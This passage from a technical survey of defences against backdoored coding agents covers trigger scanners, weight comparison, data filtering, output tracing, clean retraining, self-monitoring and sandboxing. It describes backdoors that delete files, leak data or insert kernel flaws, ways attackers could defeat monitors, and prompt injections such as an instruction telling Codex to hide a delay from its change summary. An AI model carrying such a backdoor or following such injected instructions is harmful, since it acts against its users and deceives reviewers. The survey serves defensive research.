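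Of the five misses in the larger group, two occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments, and three because the scanner selected pieces of the payload sentence. For a coding agent, the second kind of miss could still be useful, because a fragment of an unfamiliar download command would alarm anyone who read the scanner's output.

The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of the trigger often activated the backdoor, and in the smallest model a single token did so about half the time. In one Llama model, the best candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger but still activated the backdoor in every test. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words could activate the backdoors it studied. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could remove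 this advantage for testers by training the model to behave normally on near-misses.

### What nobody has tried the scanner on

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on agents, tool-call payloads, or triggers other than text in the prompt. Microsoft announced the work in February 2026 in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, noting that the scanner needs the model files, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models.

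A shell command that never changes is a fixed response, which makes it easier for the scanner to detect. But the scanner's fourth step, which uses short general-knowledge questions and measures whether the answers become alike, could miss a backdoor in a coding agent. The agent might answer normally because it has no tools to call, and if its payload runs alongside the real work, most of its output would stay the same. Someone would have to replace the questions with agent tasks and measure new commands instead.

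The memorised text may also be harder to extract. In the poisoned traces that Syros and colleagues used, the trigger is inside a tool result partway through a long session, but the scanner prompts the model to write an opening user message. Their training also scored only the model's own turns, so the model was never trained to write the tool result containing the trigger. The payload was in the scored text and might be easier to extract, but no published study has tested this for either the trigger or the payload. A backdoor made by editing a few neurons, as Zeng and colleagues did, may leave no memorised conversations to find.

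Bullwinkel, Severi and Minnich worked on both the scanner and the coding-agent backdoors. In the later paper on coding agents, they and their co-authors write that no established procedure can certify a downloaded model as free of backdoors. They do not report scanning their own models.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides some independent evidence about triggers that are not fixed phrases. It examined a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that a trigger defined by meaning leaves much less repeated text to find than a fixed marker does, although the experiment covered only the scanner's first step and each text was at most 30 tokens long.

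A trigger based on length has no words for a scanner to recover. *MetaBackdoor* reports that BAIT, an older scanner that searches for the payload instead of the trigger, failed to flag the paper's models under the recommended settings.

### Other ways to search for a trigger

Attempts to construct a trigger from scratch have worked poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a competition in which methods that adjusted an input step by step recovered about 16 percent of the triggers, roughly as many as randomly sampled sentences did. Khilar's own method is a form of weight inspection that identifies trigger words from changes in the weights, without running the model.

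*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) measures how much less the rest of the text attends to a suspected trigger in the tested model than in the base model. The true trigger ranked first among 192 candidates on every backdoored model, but an automatic search that started from random text never reached it. Candidates unrelated to the trigger all scored about the same, so their scores could not guide the search toward it. The paper recommends the measurement only for checking suspected triggers.

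Starting from the payload may seem more promising for coding agents, because there are far fewer ways to steal a password than possible triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested this approach on triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year. They searched for a change to the model's internals that made it perform the known harmful action, then interpreted that change to infer the trigger. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which requires retraining the suspect model.

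A tester without access to a model's weights can search for a trigger by feeding the model's answers back to it as new prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that this method found a trigger in 2.16 percent of rounds across six models, compared with 0.83 percent for repeating the same prompt. The method also raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. Each round takes little compute, so a tester can run many of them to make up for the low detection rate.

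A string found by any of these methods is only a candidate trigger until it changes what the agent does. The tester can put it in a file name, a source file and a log, run the matched copies in the real harness, and compare the agent's commands.

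## Inspecting and cleaning a suspect model

Running a model reveals a backdoor only if a run activates it. When Zeng and colleagues let one of their edited Nemotron models write freely from recorded sessions, it produced the payload in 98.7 percent of sessions with the trigger and 0.14 percent without it. At the lower rate, a tester who didn't know the trigger would need about 2,100 sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing the payload at least once. Examining the weights file could be much quicker, because the edit is there whether or not the backdoor activates. A defender may also be able to examine the training data and the model's written reasoning, or may try to remove the backdoor through further training without finding it first.

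### Comparing the weights with the original

If a publisher claims to offer an unchanged copy of a known model, a checksum of the two files settles the matter. Most downloaded versions are openly modified, and for those a defender can subtract one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(original)

Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every trainable weight, mostly by small amounts, because each training example adjusts all the weights that contributed to the prediction. Compressing a model rounds its weights, which also makes small changes throughout. The Lazarus edit of Nemotron instead replaced the weights of seven neurons in a layer of more than 12,000. If the defender ranks the neurons by how much their weights changed, those seven should be far above the rest, even if someone has also fine-tuned or compressed the model. Microsoft recommends the comparison for this reason,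 according to ITPro.

The comparison needs an original that the defender trusts. If a backdoor was learned from poisoned web text, or added by an insider who edited the weights before the developer released them, it would be in both files and the subtraction would cancel it out. A publisher can also name the wrong original, or offer a model merged from several others, which has no single original.

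Cryptographic signatures solve part of this problem. A developer can sign a record of where a model came from and how it was modified, and anyone who downloads the model can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Zeng and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the model is safe, since a model with a backdoor can also have a valid signature.

### Finding an edit without the original

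Zeng and colleagues tried the harder task of recognising an edited model on its own, using 114 edited models and 103 clean public ones. The edited set covered three base models and two kinds of trigger, with 19 versions of each combination.

Their detector checks neurons for features that the attack tends to leave. In the basic version of the attack, the two lists of weights that detect the trigger, g and u, are the same. The output list, d, points towards a single token and is unusually large. The researchers took two more features from how language models had recognised the edits: whether the combined size of the three lists is extreme for the layer, and whether all three lists rank near the top or bottom of the layer by size.

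They fitted the detector on 151 models and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited.

| Feature | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of g and u | 77% | 13% |
| d points towards one token | 77% | 10% |
| Size of d | 71% | 16% |
| Combined size of g, u and d | 83% | 45% |
| Agreement of the three rankings | 86% | 32% |
| All five | 91% | 10% |

With all five features, the detector caught 32 of the 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones. Because the samples are small, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 77 to 98 percent for the detection rate and 2 to 26 percent for the false-alarm rate.

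The test was also easier than a real search would be. Every edited model had the same harmless payload, and 18 of the 19 versions in each combination differed only in a few training settings. Because the researchers split the models at random within each group, the detector had almost certainly been trained on models very similar to those it was tested on. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on this family of edits.

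Their own mathematics suggests one way in which other edits could be harder to find. They prove a minimum for the largest combined size among the edited neurons:

largest value of ‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × ‖d‖ ≥ C / N

Here N is the number of edited neurons and C depends on how strongly the edit pushes the model towards the payload. The guaranteed minimum shrinks as N grows, so an edit spread over many neurons might not make any single neuron stand out. The detection test included only edits of six or seven neurons, not the 60-neuron version that covered 15 harness formats.

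### Language models as auditors

The researchers also gave each model to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and asked whether someone had tampered with it. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours. They had no original for comparison and no hint about the attack.

| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
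| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

When either auditor judged a model to be edited, it was nearly always right. Neither could reliably confirm that a model was clean, because Astra never called any model clean and Opus 5.5 called 41 percent of the edited models clean. A buyer could therefore use such an audit to reject a model but not to approve one.

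These rates come from laboratory tests of one kind of edit, so they only partly address Kevin Kirkwood's complaint that Microsoft recommended AI auditors without giving operational error rates or costs. The two-hour limit caps the time per audit but gives little indication of the price.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a site that scans many models than for a team choosing between a few. The automatic detector wrongly flags about 10 percent of clean models, so a site that checked a million of them would have nearly 100,000 false alarms to investigate. A team choosing between three models can drop the one that is flagged.

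### When the backdoor came from fine-tuning

Training on poisoned examples changes the weights broadly, as legitimate fine-tuning does, so there is no small group of rewritten neurons to find. The same training run may have taught the model both the backdoor and its useful skills. A large weight change (ΔW) therefore shows only that someone trained the model, which the publisher has usually disclosed.

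Boisvert and colleagues tested a more refined comparison called Watch the Weights on their backdoored web and customer-service agents. It works in three steps:

1. It subtracts the original weights and breaks the difference into separate directions of change, ordered by size: ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …
2. It runs the model on data believed to be clean and records how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with the largest of these directions.
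3. It flags any later task on which the alignment is outside the recorded range.

If the backdoor accounts for one of the large directions, a task with the trigger should produce unusual activity along that direction. The method flagged every malicious case, but it also flagged 97 percent of harmless customer-service tasks and every harmless web task. It therefore could not distinguish malicious tasks from harmless ones for the web agent, and could barely do so for the customer-service agent.

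The researchers blame the data used in the second step. For customer service, the data was mostly general tool-use examples, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. For the web agent, they used 10,000 traces that a different project had collected from the same simulated websites, and the result was still useless. A coding team could calibrate the method on its own repositories, which might work better, but nobody has shown that it does. Khilar's method uses the same subtraction differently, recovering trigger words from changes in the weights, and the tester can then try those words in a real harness.

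### Screening the training data

A team that trains its own model can look for poisoned examples before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues ran four ready-made filter models over their poisoned datasets. They had inserted the poison directly into one pair of datasets, and a misled teacher model had produced it in the other pair. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned examples flagged, followed by the share of clean examples flagged.

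| Filter | Web, inserted | Customer service, inserted | Web, misled teacher | Customer service, misled teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

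The filters flagged hardly any of the directly inserted poison, and two of them flagged clean customer-service examples clearly more often than poisoned ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard reacted to the addresses and card numbers that such conversations normally contain. These results are expected from filters that look for harmful content, since a trigger alone contains none and sending data to a server is normal for an agent.

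AprielGuard did much better on the web traces from the misled teacher, which contain an injected instruction as well as a trigger and so give a filter something to recognise. Boisvert and colleagues argue that filtering still wasn't enough, because the remaining poisoned examples would plant the backdoor. About 380 of the 1,242 examples would remain. But in their experiments with inserted poison, 225 examples were the fewest that led to any successful attacks and 454 gave 99 percent success, so a backdoor planted with 380 could be anywhere from weak to highly reliable.

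The argument is stronger for customer service, where the best filter would leave 158 of 200 poisoned examples and 100 had been enough. But 158 may be too high, because the researchers counted a detection only when a filter flagged the turn containing the injection, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard often flagged a different turn in the same conversation. Discarding whole conversations would remove more of the poisoned examples, along with half of the clean data.

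GPT-5 models were also tested as judges of the agent's actions while it worked. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action by the web agent with no false alarms, but the larger GPT-5 caught only 29 percent. In customer service, GPT-5 mini caught none and flagged 89 percent of the harmless cases. The same judge can therefore work perfectly in one setting and do more harm than good in another. None of these tests involved code, where whether a shell command is suspicious depends on the task at least as much as it does for an action in customer service.

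### Tracing a harmful output back to its source

Searching a dataset for poisoned files is easier once someone has seen the payload. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from one reported insecure suggestion by a code-completion model and looks for the training files that taught the model to make it. CodeTracer needs the fine-tuning data but no record of the training run.

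1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the suggestion and writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour that ignores details such as variable names.
2. The program splits every training file into functions and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It scores a file d by its closest match to the unsafe code c, score(c, d) = maxᵢ similarity(c, dᵢ), and keeps the 500 highest-scoring files.
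3. The language model compares each of the 500 with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on 80,000 clean Python files, adding 20 poisoned files for most attacks. Across eight published attacks and three kinds of security flaw, it missed at most 3 percent of the poisoned files. Ten other tracing methods missed between 17 and 100 percent. After the traced files were removed from the training data, the attacks succeeded at most 3 percent of the time. Each trace took under a minute and cost about 33 cents.

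The reported false-alarm rate is close to zero partly because the third step examines only 500 of the 80,000 files, so the program can't wrongly flag more than about 0.6 percent of them. In one case it flagged 40 clean files along with the 20 planted ones. Two-thirds of the flagged files were therefore clean, but a person could still read all 60 in an afternoon. The 500-file limit also means that if 2,000 files are poisoned, the program will miss at least 1,500 of them.

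Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that the three flaws are common in ordinary code, so the false-alarm rate means little unless the clean files include similar code. It also notes that the same model writes the description and judges the candidates. However, Gao and colleagues repeated part of the test with other models, including one from a different developer, and reported similar accuracy.

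CodeTracer can't find a backdoor until the backdoor has done visible harm. It also relies on the initial report being accurate, so a false report could lead it to flag harmless files. Deleting the poisoned files doesn't change a model already trained on them, so the developer has to fine-tune again from a clean starting point. Someone who downloaded only the finished weights has no training files to trace.

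Gao and colleagues leave agents to future work. Inspecting and cleaning an agent might be simpler than doing the same for a code-suggestion model if the attacker inserted poisoned traces directly into the training data, because those traces would probably contain the attacker's command or server address word for word. It would be harder if the agent had learned the backdoor from a backdoored teacher whose traces never show the payload.

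### Reading the model's reasoning

Many research backdoors make the model write something that shows it has recognised the trigger. Syros and colleagues' backdoor worked on new projects only when its training traces included reasoning that mentioned the trigger. In the training example that Wang and colleagues print for their shell agent, the agent writes in its thought before the malicious download that it has detected a trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave each type of trigger a fixed phrase that the model writes when it recognises that trigger, so that they could measure recognition separately from the harmful action.

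A model trained this way writes the link between the cue and the command in its reasoning, where a person or program reading the full trace can catch it. The reader doesn't need to know the trigger, only to notice that the stated reason for a command has nothing to do with the developer's task. The reasoning may also identify the cue, which would take a tester thousands of runs to find by chance. But the link appears in the trace only when the trigger is present, so reading traces is more useful for catching a backdoor in use than for inspecting a model in advance.

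Research shows a backdoored model's reasoning can also look entirely ordinary, so a clean reasoning trace isn't reliable evidence that the model is safe.

### Whether more training removes a backdoor

If inspection finds nothing conclusive, a developer might fine-tune the model on clean data to try to remove any backdoor. In the best-known study to cast doubt on this approach, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training could also teach the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. Such a model would do better on the developers' tests but still respond to the real trigger.

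Wang and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning on backdoored agents in the same year. They assumed the victim downloads a backdoored model and adapts it before use, and they describe their backdoors as "extremely robust" to training on trustworthy data. Later results are more mixed. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors survived almost intact, as did those of Syros and colleagues and Hu and colleagues under the later training they tried. But training on clean coding traces removed most of the effect of Zhan and colleagues' backdoor.

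A standard approximation helps explain why the results differ. Let L_b measure how badly the model performs the backdoor, so that a low value means a reliable one, and let L_c be the same measure for the clean task. A small training step of size η on clean data changes the backdoor's loss by about

change in L_b ≈ −η (∇L_b · ∇L_c)

The gradients ∇L_b and ∇L_c are the directions in weight space that most increase the backdoor loss and the clean-task loss. If their dot product is negative, training on the clean task weakens the backdoor. If it stays near zero, clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged, however long it lasts. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

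Clean data is therefore most likely to remove a backdoor when it trains the same weights toward conflicting behavior, for instance by pairing nearly the same context with a normal next step. Data about unrelated tasks may leave the backdoor intact. An attacker can also prepare a model to resist this cleaning. Huang and colleagues cite work by Cui and others that deliberately aligns the two gradients, and Zhan and colleagues made one model's backdoor much harder to remove by giving the model an extra round of training before release.

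However, training on clean data similar to the poisoned data doesn't always remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues' web agent kept its backdoor at full strength after training on a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned. Training with larger steps might have removed it, but could also have damaged the model's useful skills.

Pruning is an older idea that suits Lazarus-style edits better. The defender switches off neurons that are barely active on ordinary inputs, then fine-tunes the model to repair any damage. The edited neurons are designed to be barely active on ordinary inputs, and removing one would probably corrupt the payload command. But Zeng and colleagues caution that this only makes the edited neurons candidates for pruning, and doesn't show that any particular pruning rule would remove the payload.

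### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Defensive poisoning is meant to create the conflict that clean data may lack. The defender doesn't know the attacker's backdoor, so they plant their own, with a trigger they know. They then train the model to stop responding to that trigger, in the hope that this will also remove the attacker's backdoor. Huang and colleagues test the approach broadly on agents that call tools. They credit it to earlier work on language models by Lin and others and by Kim and Lee.

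The researchers used one model, Qwen3-8B, on simulated office, banking and household tasks. The triggers were a location, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal writing style, and the payloads included deleting a folder, emailing an outsider and transferring money. Before any cleaning, the backdoors worked nearly 100 percent of the time with the trigger and never without it. The researchers then ran 115 experiments in which they planted one backdoor (B) on top of another (A).

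This step alone erased A in about 56 percent of the experiments. In the rest, A's trigger still had some effect:

| Outcome for A | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Its trigger now set off B's payload | 19 |
| It worked as before, or nearly so | 15 |
| It survived in weakened form | 10 |

These add up to 44 experiments, but 44 percent of 115 is about 51, so one of the published figures is slightly off. The definitions also favor the defender. A backdoor counted as erased if its payload appeared in up to 5 percent of runs with the trigger. At a 5 percent rate, an agent that encountered the trigger 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of carrying out the payload at least once.

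The researchers then trained B out of the model in one of two ways. Some models learned to ignore B's trigger and do the user's task. Others learned to say that they had recognised the trigger, refuse the hidden action and then do the task. The rate at which A's payload ran fell below 5 percent in 21 of 22 cases with the first method and in 14 of 18 with the second. The first method may work better, but the difference could be due to chance. It also lowered ordinary task success by about four percentage points.

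Thirty-five successes in 40 is a good result for a method that never uses A's trigger. It is harder to tell how much of it is due to the second backdoor, B, because each round also trained the model on ordinary traces, and the main results don't include a backdoored model given the same amount of clean training without B.

The first step always changed backdoor A when its trigger was the same type as backdoor B's, for example when both were locations. Huang and colleagues explain that the two backdoors then share a recognition phrase, so training on B overwrites the link between that phrase and A's payload. In practice, the defender wouldn't know which phrase the attacker had used, if any, or even what type of trigger to imitate. The pattern may also be largely due to how the researchers built their backdoors.

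An attacker can also plant several backdoors in the same model. When there were two to four, planting B erased only 36 percent of them. Training B out of the model then removed the original backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. When the researchers assumed that the defender already knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained that backdoor out, 52 of the other 60 fell below 5 percent. The backdoors that remained were concentrated in certain models, and removing the network-address backdoor did the least to remove the others.

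All of these triggers were in the system prompt or the user's message. Nobody has tried the procedure on a trigger that a coding agent reads in a file or log. The researchers consider other agent frameworks the most important open question.

### Why zero on a known trigger isn't enough

After any of these treatments, a developer will naturally want to test whether the backdoor is gone by trying the trigger they know. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, this test would have been misleading. A defender who could test only B would have seen almost perfect results in all 40 cases, since B's payload disappeared in 37 and fell to 1 or 2 percent in the other three. But A still worked at least 5 percent of the time in five of the 40.

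A test can also report zero because it checks for the wrong action. In the 19 experiments where A's trigger set off B's payload, a check for A's payload alone would have found little or nothing, though the trigger still controlled the agent. This is a reason to give the defensive backdoor a harmless and conspicuous action. An unfamiliar input that produced that action would then alert the defender to an unknown trigger.

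Even when no harmful action remains, the model may still recognise the trigger. In all three models that Huang and colleagues tested for this after training them to refuse, the recognition phrase appeared every time B's trigger did. They also looked inside one model with a method called J-lens, which estimates the words that each layer is pushing the model towards. In simplified form, the scores for a layer ℓ are

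scores = U × J × h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the layer's internal state, J estimates how a change in that state affects the final layer, and U converts the result into a score for each token. After the cleaning, the model behaved normally when it saw A's trigger, but words connected with the backdoor were still among the ten highest-scoring in some of the middle layers.

The same method showed trigger-related words in the uncleaned model even when the trigger was absent, until the last layer steered the model to a normal answer. This suggests that a backdoor might be visible inside a model without its trigger. But the researchers calculated J from the backdoor's own training examples, which a defender wouldn't have, and they show results for only one model.

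It is unknown whether a cleaned model is still dangerous if it recognizes the trigger. Later fine-tuning might reconnect that recognition to a harmful action more easily than it could create a backdoor from scratch, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this. A team that can get a trustworthy copy of the original model therefore has little reason to clean a suspect one, since it can redo the fine-tuning on data it has checked.

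## Limiting what a backdoored agent can do

Testing and inspection can both miss a backdoor, so a team also needs to limit what the agent's commands can reach. These limits work even if nobody knows the trigger, because a firewall blocks a forbidden connection regardless of why the model attempted it. The harness often runs commands with the developer's privileges by default, which is why Syros and colleagues' payloads could delete the working directory, leak later shell commands and open the machine to remote control.

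No published experiment appears to have run a backdoored coding agent under such limits and measured the remaining harm. The table is therefore an inference from how the payloads and the limits work. Its last column covers a security flaw written into code the developer asked for, a payload that needs no suspicious command.

| Measure | Deleted files | Leaked data | Remote access | Flaw in requested code |
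|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable workspace | Limits the loss to unsaved work | Removes a leaking shell setting afterwards | Ends the access when the workspace goes | No effect |
| Blocked network traffic | No effect | Stops it, except through permitted services | Stops it, if the block covers both directions | No effect |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Protect copies on other machines | Limit what can leak and how long it stays useful | Limit how far the attacker can go | No effect |
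| Human approval of commands | Stops it if the person notices | Stops it if the person notices | Stops it if the person notices | Little effect, since the edit looks like the requested work |
| Review before merging | Catches deletions in the proposed change | Too late | Catches access hidden in the code | May catch it |

### Workspaces, networks and credentials

A disposable workspace is typically a virtual machine that holds a copy of the repository and that the team deletes after each job. If the agent wipes the copy, the developer loses at most that job's work. The command-leaking payload changes the user's shell settings, so on an ordinary computer it would keep working long after the task, but deleting the workspace deletes those settings too. This protection fails if the developer shares their home folder with the workspace to keep their usual settings, because the agent then changes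 the real settings file.

Deleting the workspace can't take back data that has already left, so network traffic also needs to be restricted. Blocking only outgoing traffic may not stop the remote-control payload, which waits for the attacker to connect, but it does stop payloads that fetch a script, such as the one in the web-server demonstration that TechRadar describes. Backdoors made by editing a few neurons are especially likely to rely on a download because they favour short commands, although a command that deletes everything is also short and needs no download.

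An agent can still leak data through a service it is allowed to use. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes an attack on agents that review proposed changes on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and running builds. Researchers at Manifold Security hid an instruction in a change's description. The reviewer's agent then started a build in another project, read a confidential page that the attacker couldn't open, and posted its contents in a comment the attacker could read.

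This was a prompt injection, but a backdoored model could make the same calls. The reviewer's credentials permitted all of them, and the data never went to an unfamiliar address. Credentials limited to the project under review would have kept the agent from reaching the confidential page. Manifold had also set the agent to run tools without asking, so the reviewer had no chance to question a build in an unrelated project.

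Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker gains from a leak, but only if the agent can't obtain new ones. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports on two malicious releases of a Python package in November 2026. Their code copied stored passwords and keys and requested new access tokens from cloud services. StepSecurity, which analysed the releases, found no confirmation that any service had issued one. It also warned that replacing stored secrets doesn't cancel tokens already issued. A backdoored agent with a shell could run the same kind of code, so its workspace shouldn't have a cloud identity that lets programs request tokens.

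Human approval works only if people read the requests. A single task can involve dozens of tool calls, and few developers would study that many. Asking only about commands that use the network, credentials or files outside the workspace keeps the number manageable. But the text of a command may not reveal its effect, because "run the tests" can start a script that the agent wrote several steps earlier. The operating system or virtual machine therefore has to enforce limits on network access, since a program that scans commands for suspicious words could miss such a script.

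### A flaw in the code the developer asked for

These measures would not prevent the behavior in AISLE's Linux kernel demonstration. Its author, Patrik Mada, gave each of his five backdoored models 941 tasks that asked for a security fix. All five added an unrequested line to all 613 kernel fixes and to none of the 328 others, and they still made the correct fix each time. The line typically appeared four lines into the function. To add it, a model needed only permission to edit the file, which a developer has to grant to get any fix.

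The 100 percent figure should be treated with some caution. AISLE sells security software, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the test. Only four kernel files were completely new to the models, although those four supplied 463 of the prompts. The added line also printed a conspicuous message, so anyone who read the whole change would have noticed it. A real attacker would choose something more like a missing input check, which looks like an ordinary mistake. The code-completion model in *Poison with Style* produced flaws of that kind, so an agent could plausibly do the same.

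Review before merging is the main defence, and reviewers have to read the change itself. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious library wrote an instruction file for Codex. The file told the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of the summary of the change, so a reviewer who read only the summary would have missed it. The attack worked even though Codex's internet access was off.

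Even careful review can miss a backdoor. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) recounts how attackers put one into the repository of XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, in 2024. The code became active only when OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, used the library. Automated tools don't solve this problem. According to *ROSA* (2025), backdoor detection in program code is still limited in scope and automation.

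Suppose a reviewer catches nine flawed changes in ten, and a backdoored model writes 20 of them. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The reviewer would also catch about 18 of the 20 flaws. That should end the model's use, but only if someone notices that the flaws share a source and doesn't mistake them for ordinary errors.

Other lasting changes are easier to find. In Yang and colleagues' attacks, planted code replaced encryption keys, redirected the project to the attacker's servers or created hidden access that did nothing during the task. Deleting the workspace won't help if the team has merged such a change. The researchers verified their attacks by comparing the sensitive files before and after each run, and a team can use the same comparison as a defence.

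### Incoming text and outgoing commands

Many defences for agents examine incoming text. In guidance on tool-using agents, Microsoft (2026) recommends its Prompt Shields filter for inspecting tool responses and descriptions as they enter the agent's context. Another Microsoft technique, spotlighting, puts markers around outside text so that the model can tell data from instructions.

Neither defence is designed for a bare trigger, which contains no instruction for a filter to find. Spotlighting tells the model not to obey the marked text, but a backdoored model only has to read the trigger for the backdoor to activate. Nobody appears to have tested either defence on a backdoored coding agent. The closest evidence comes from Boisvert and colleagues, whose best filter for web traces caught most of the poisoned examples that contained an injected instruction but very few of those that didn't.

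While an incoming filter examines the tool result oₖ, a check on outgoing tool calls looks for the payload by comparing the action aₖ with the user's request. If a developer asked for a list of TODO comments, a command that downloads and runs a script is suspicious whether it came from a backdoor, an injection or a mistake. The check can also compare the action's destination and the files it affects with a list of what the task needs.

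Checking each call separately may miss an attack whose calls all look reasonable alone, as in the Azure DevOps attack. Detecting such an attack requires a record of the whole sequence. The check would also miss a flaw in requested code, because editing the file is part of the task.

### ReAgent

Li and colleagues built an automatic check on the agent's behaviour called ReAgent. It compares what the agent does with what it says it is doing, and has two parts:

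1. After each step, a language model judges whether the action matches the thought that the agent wrote before it.
2. When the task is over, the model reads only the agent's thoughts and reconstructs the request that would explain them. It then judges whether this reconstruction matches the user's real request.

The two parts are meant to catch the attack whether or not the agent's written thoughts reveal it. If the agent writes an innocent thought and then deletes files, the first check should catch the mismatch. If the agent writes that it will delete the files, the reconstructed request should include a deletion that the user never asked for.

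The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on data in which half the examples contained a backdoor. The agents worked in a shell, a database and a simulated shop. The trigger was always an ordinary word or file extension in the user's request. The backdoors made the agents delete files, delete database rows or always choose one brand. Each range below covers the three models.

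| Task | Missed, payload in thoughts and actions | Missed, payload in actions only | Harmless behaviour flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 24–30% | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | 4–10% | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | 12–37% | 10–48% | 12–24% |

With the newer GPT-4o, ReAgent missed 12 percent of the payloads in the shell and raised false alarms 6 percent of the time. In one comparison, asking the model to explain its judgements cut false alarms from 38 to 6 percent and missed payloads from 14 to 10 percent.

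Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate is a burden when real attacks are rare. If one task in 1,000 set off a backdoor and ReAgent caught three-quarters of those attacks, only about one alarm in 70 would be real. Developers used to dismissing false alarms might dismiss the real ones too.

A more serious problem is that the suspect model judges itself. Li and colleagues assume that a backdoored model can still analyse its own behaviour, because users wouldn't adopt a model that lacked this ability. But an attacker could leave the ability intact and train the model to approve its own payload whenever the trigger is present. Using a separate, trusted model as the judge would remove this weakness. In the researchers' tests, simple text-similarity scores weren't a good substitute for a judge model, because the real and reconstructed requests often differed by only a few words.

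The second check also runs too late to prevent damage. It was the stronger of the two against backdoors that appear in the agent's thoughts, as Syros and colleagues' backdoor does, so ReAgent might well detect that backdoor, but perhaps only after the files were gone. The first check could prevent harm if the harness held each command until the judge approved it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent works poorly against a payload that fits the request, such as choosing Adidas when the user asked for sneakers. A coding agent that writes an insecure version of a requested function poses the same problem.

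### Microsoft's advice

*Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*, Microsoft's November 2026 post on neuron-editing backdoors, was published with recommendations for users. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises comparing every model with its declared base before deployment and after each update, testing for hidden triggers, and having advanced AI agents audit the weights. It also recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running generated code in isolated sandboxes with restricted outgoing traffic, and having a person approve high-impact tool calls, such as those that run commands or change permissions. According to ITPro, Microsoft also wants every uploaded model scanned, with a clear statement that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety.

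The advice on AI auditors rests on the most direct measurements, from Zeng and colleagues' tests on one family of edits. The advice to compare a model with its base model follows from how those edits change the weights, and the comparison would be much less informative about a backdoor from fine-tuning. Researchers have tested trigger searches mainly on chat models with short, fixed triggers.

The advice on permissions, sandboxes, traffic and approval rests on general security practice. Syros and colleagues also recommend sandboxing and minimal privileges, but they didn't test them. The lack of experiments matters little for the technical limits, because a team can check directly that a sandbox can't reach a forbidden address. But approval depends on a developer noticing one bad command among many good ones, and the studies of backdoored agents don't show how often that would happen.

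### A configuration for an unvetted model

Suppose a small company wants to use its own hardware to run a downloaded model on a private repository. It has no trustworthy original to compare the model against, and its tests have found no backdoor. The settings below assume the model has one anyway.

| Setting | Reason | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed copy of the model and its chat template, with automatic updates off | An update could introduce a new attack | Someone has to check and install each new version |
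| A new virtual machine for each job, with no shared folders | Deletions and changed shell settings disappear with it | Jobs start more slowly and can't reuse earlier downloads |
| No network traffic in or out, except to the model's server and an internal store of approved packages | Stops leaks, downloaded scripts and remote control | The agent can't read online documentation, and someone has to approve new packages |
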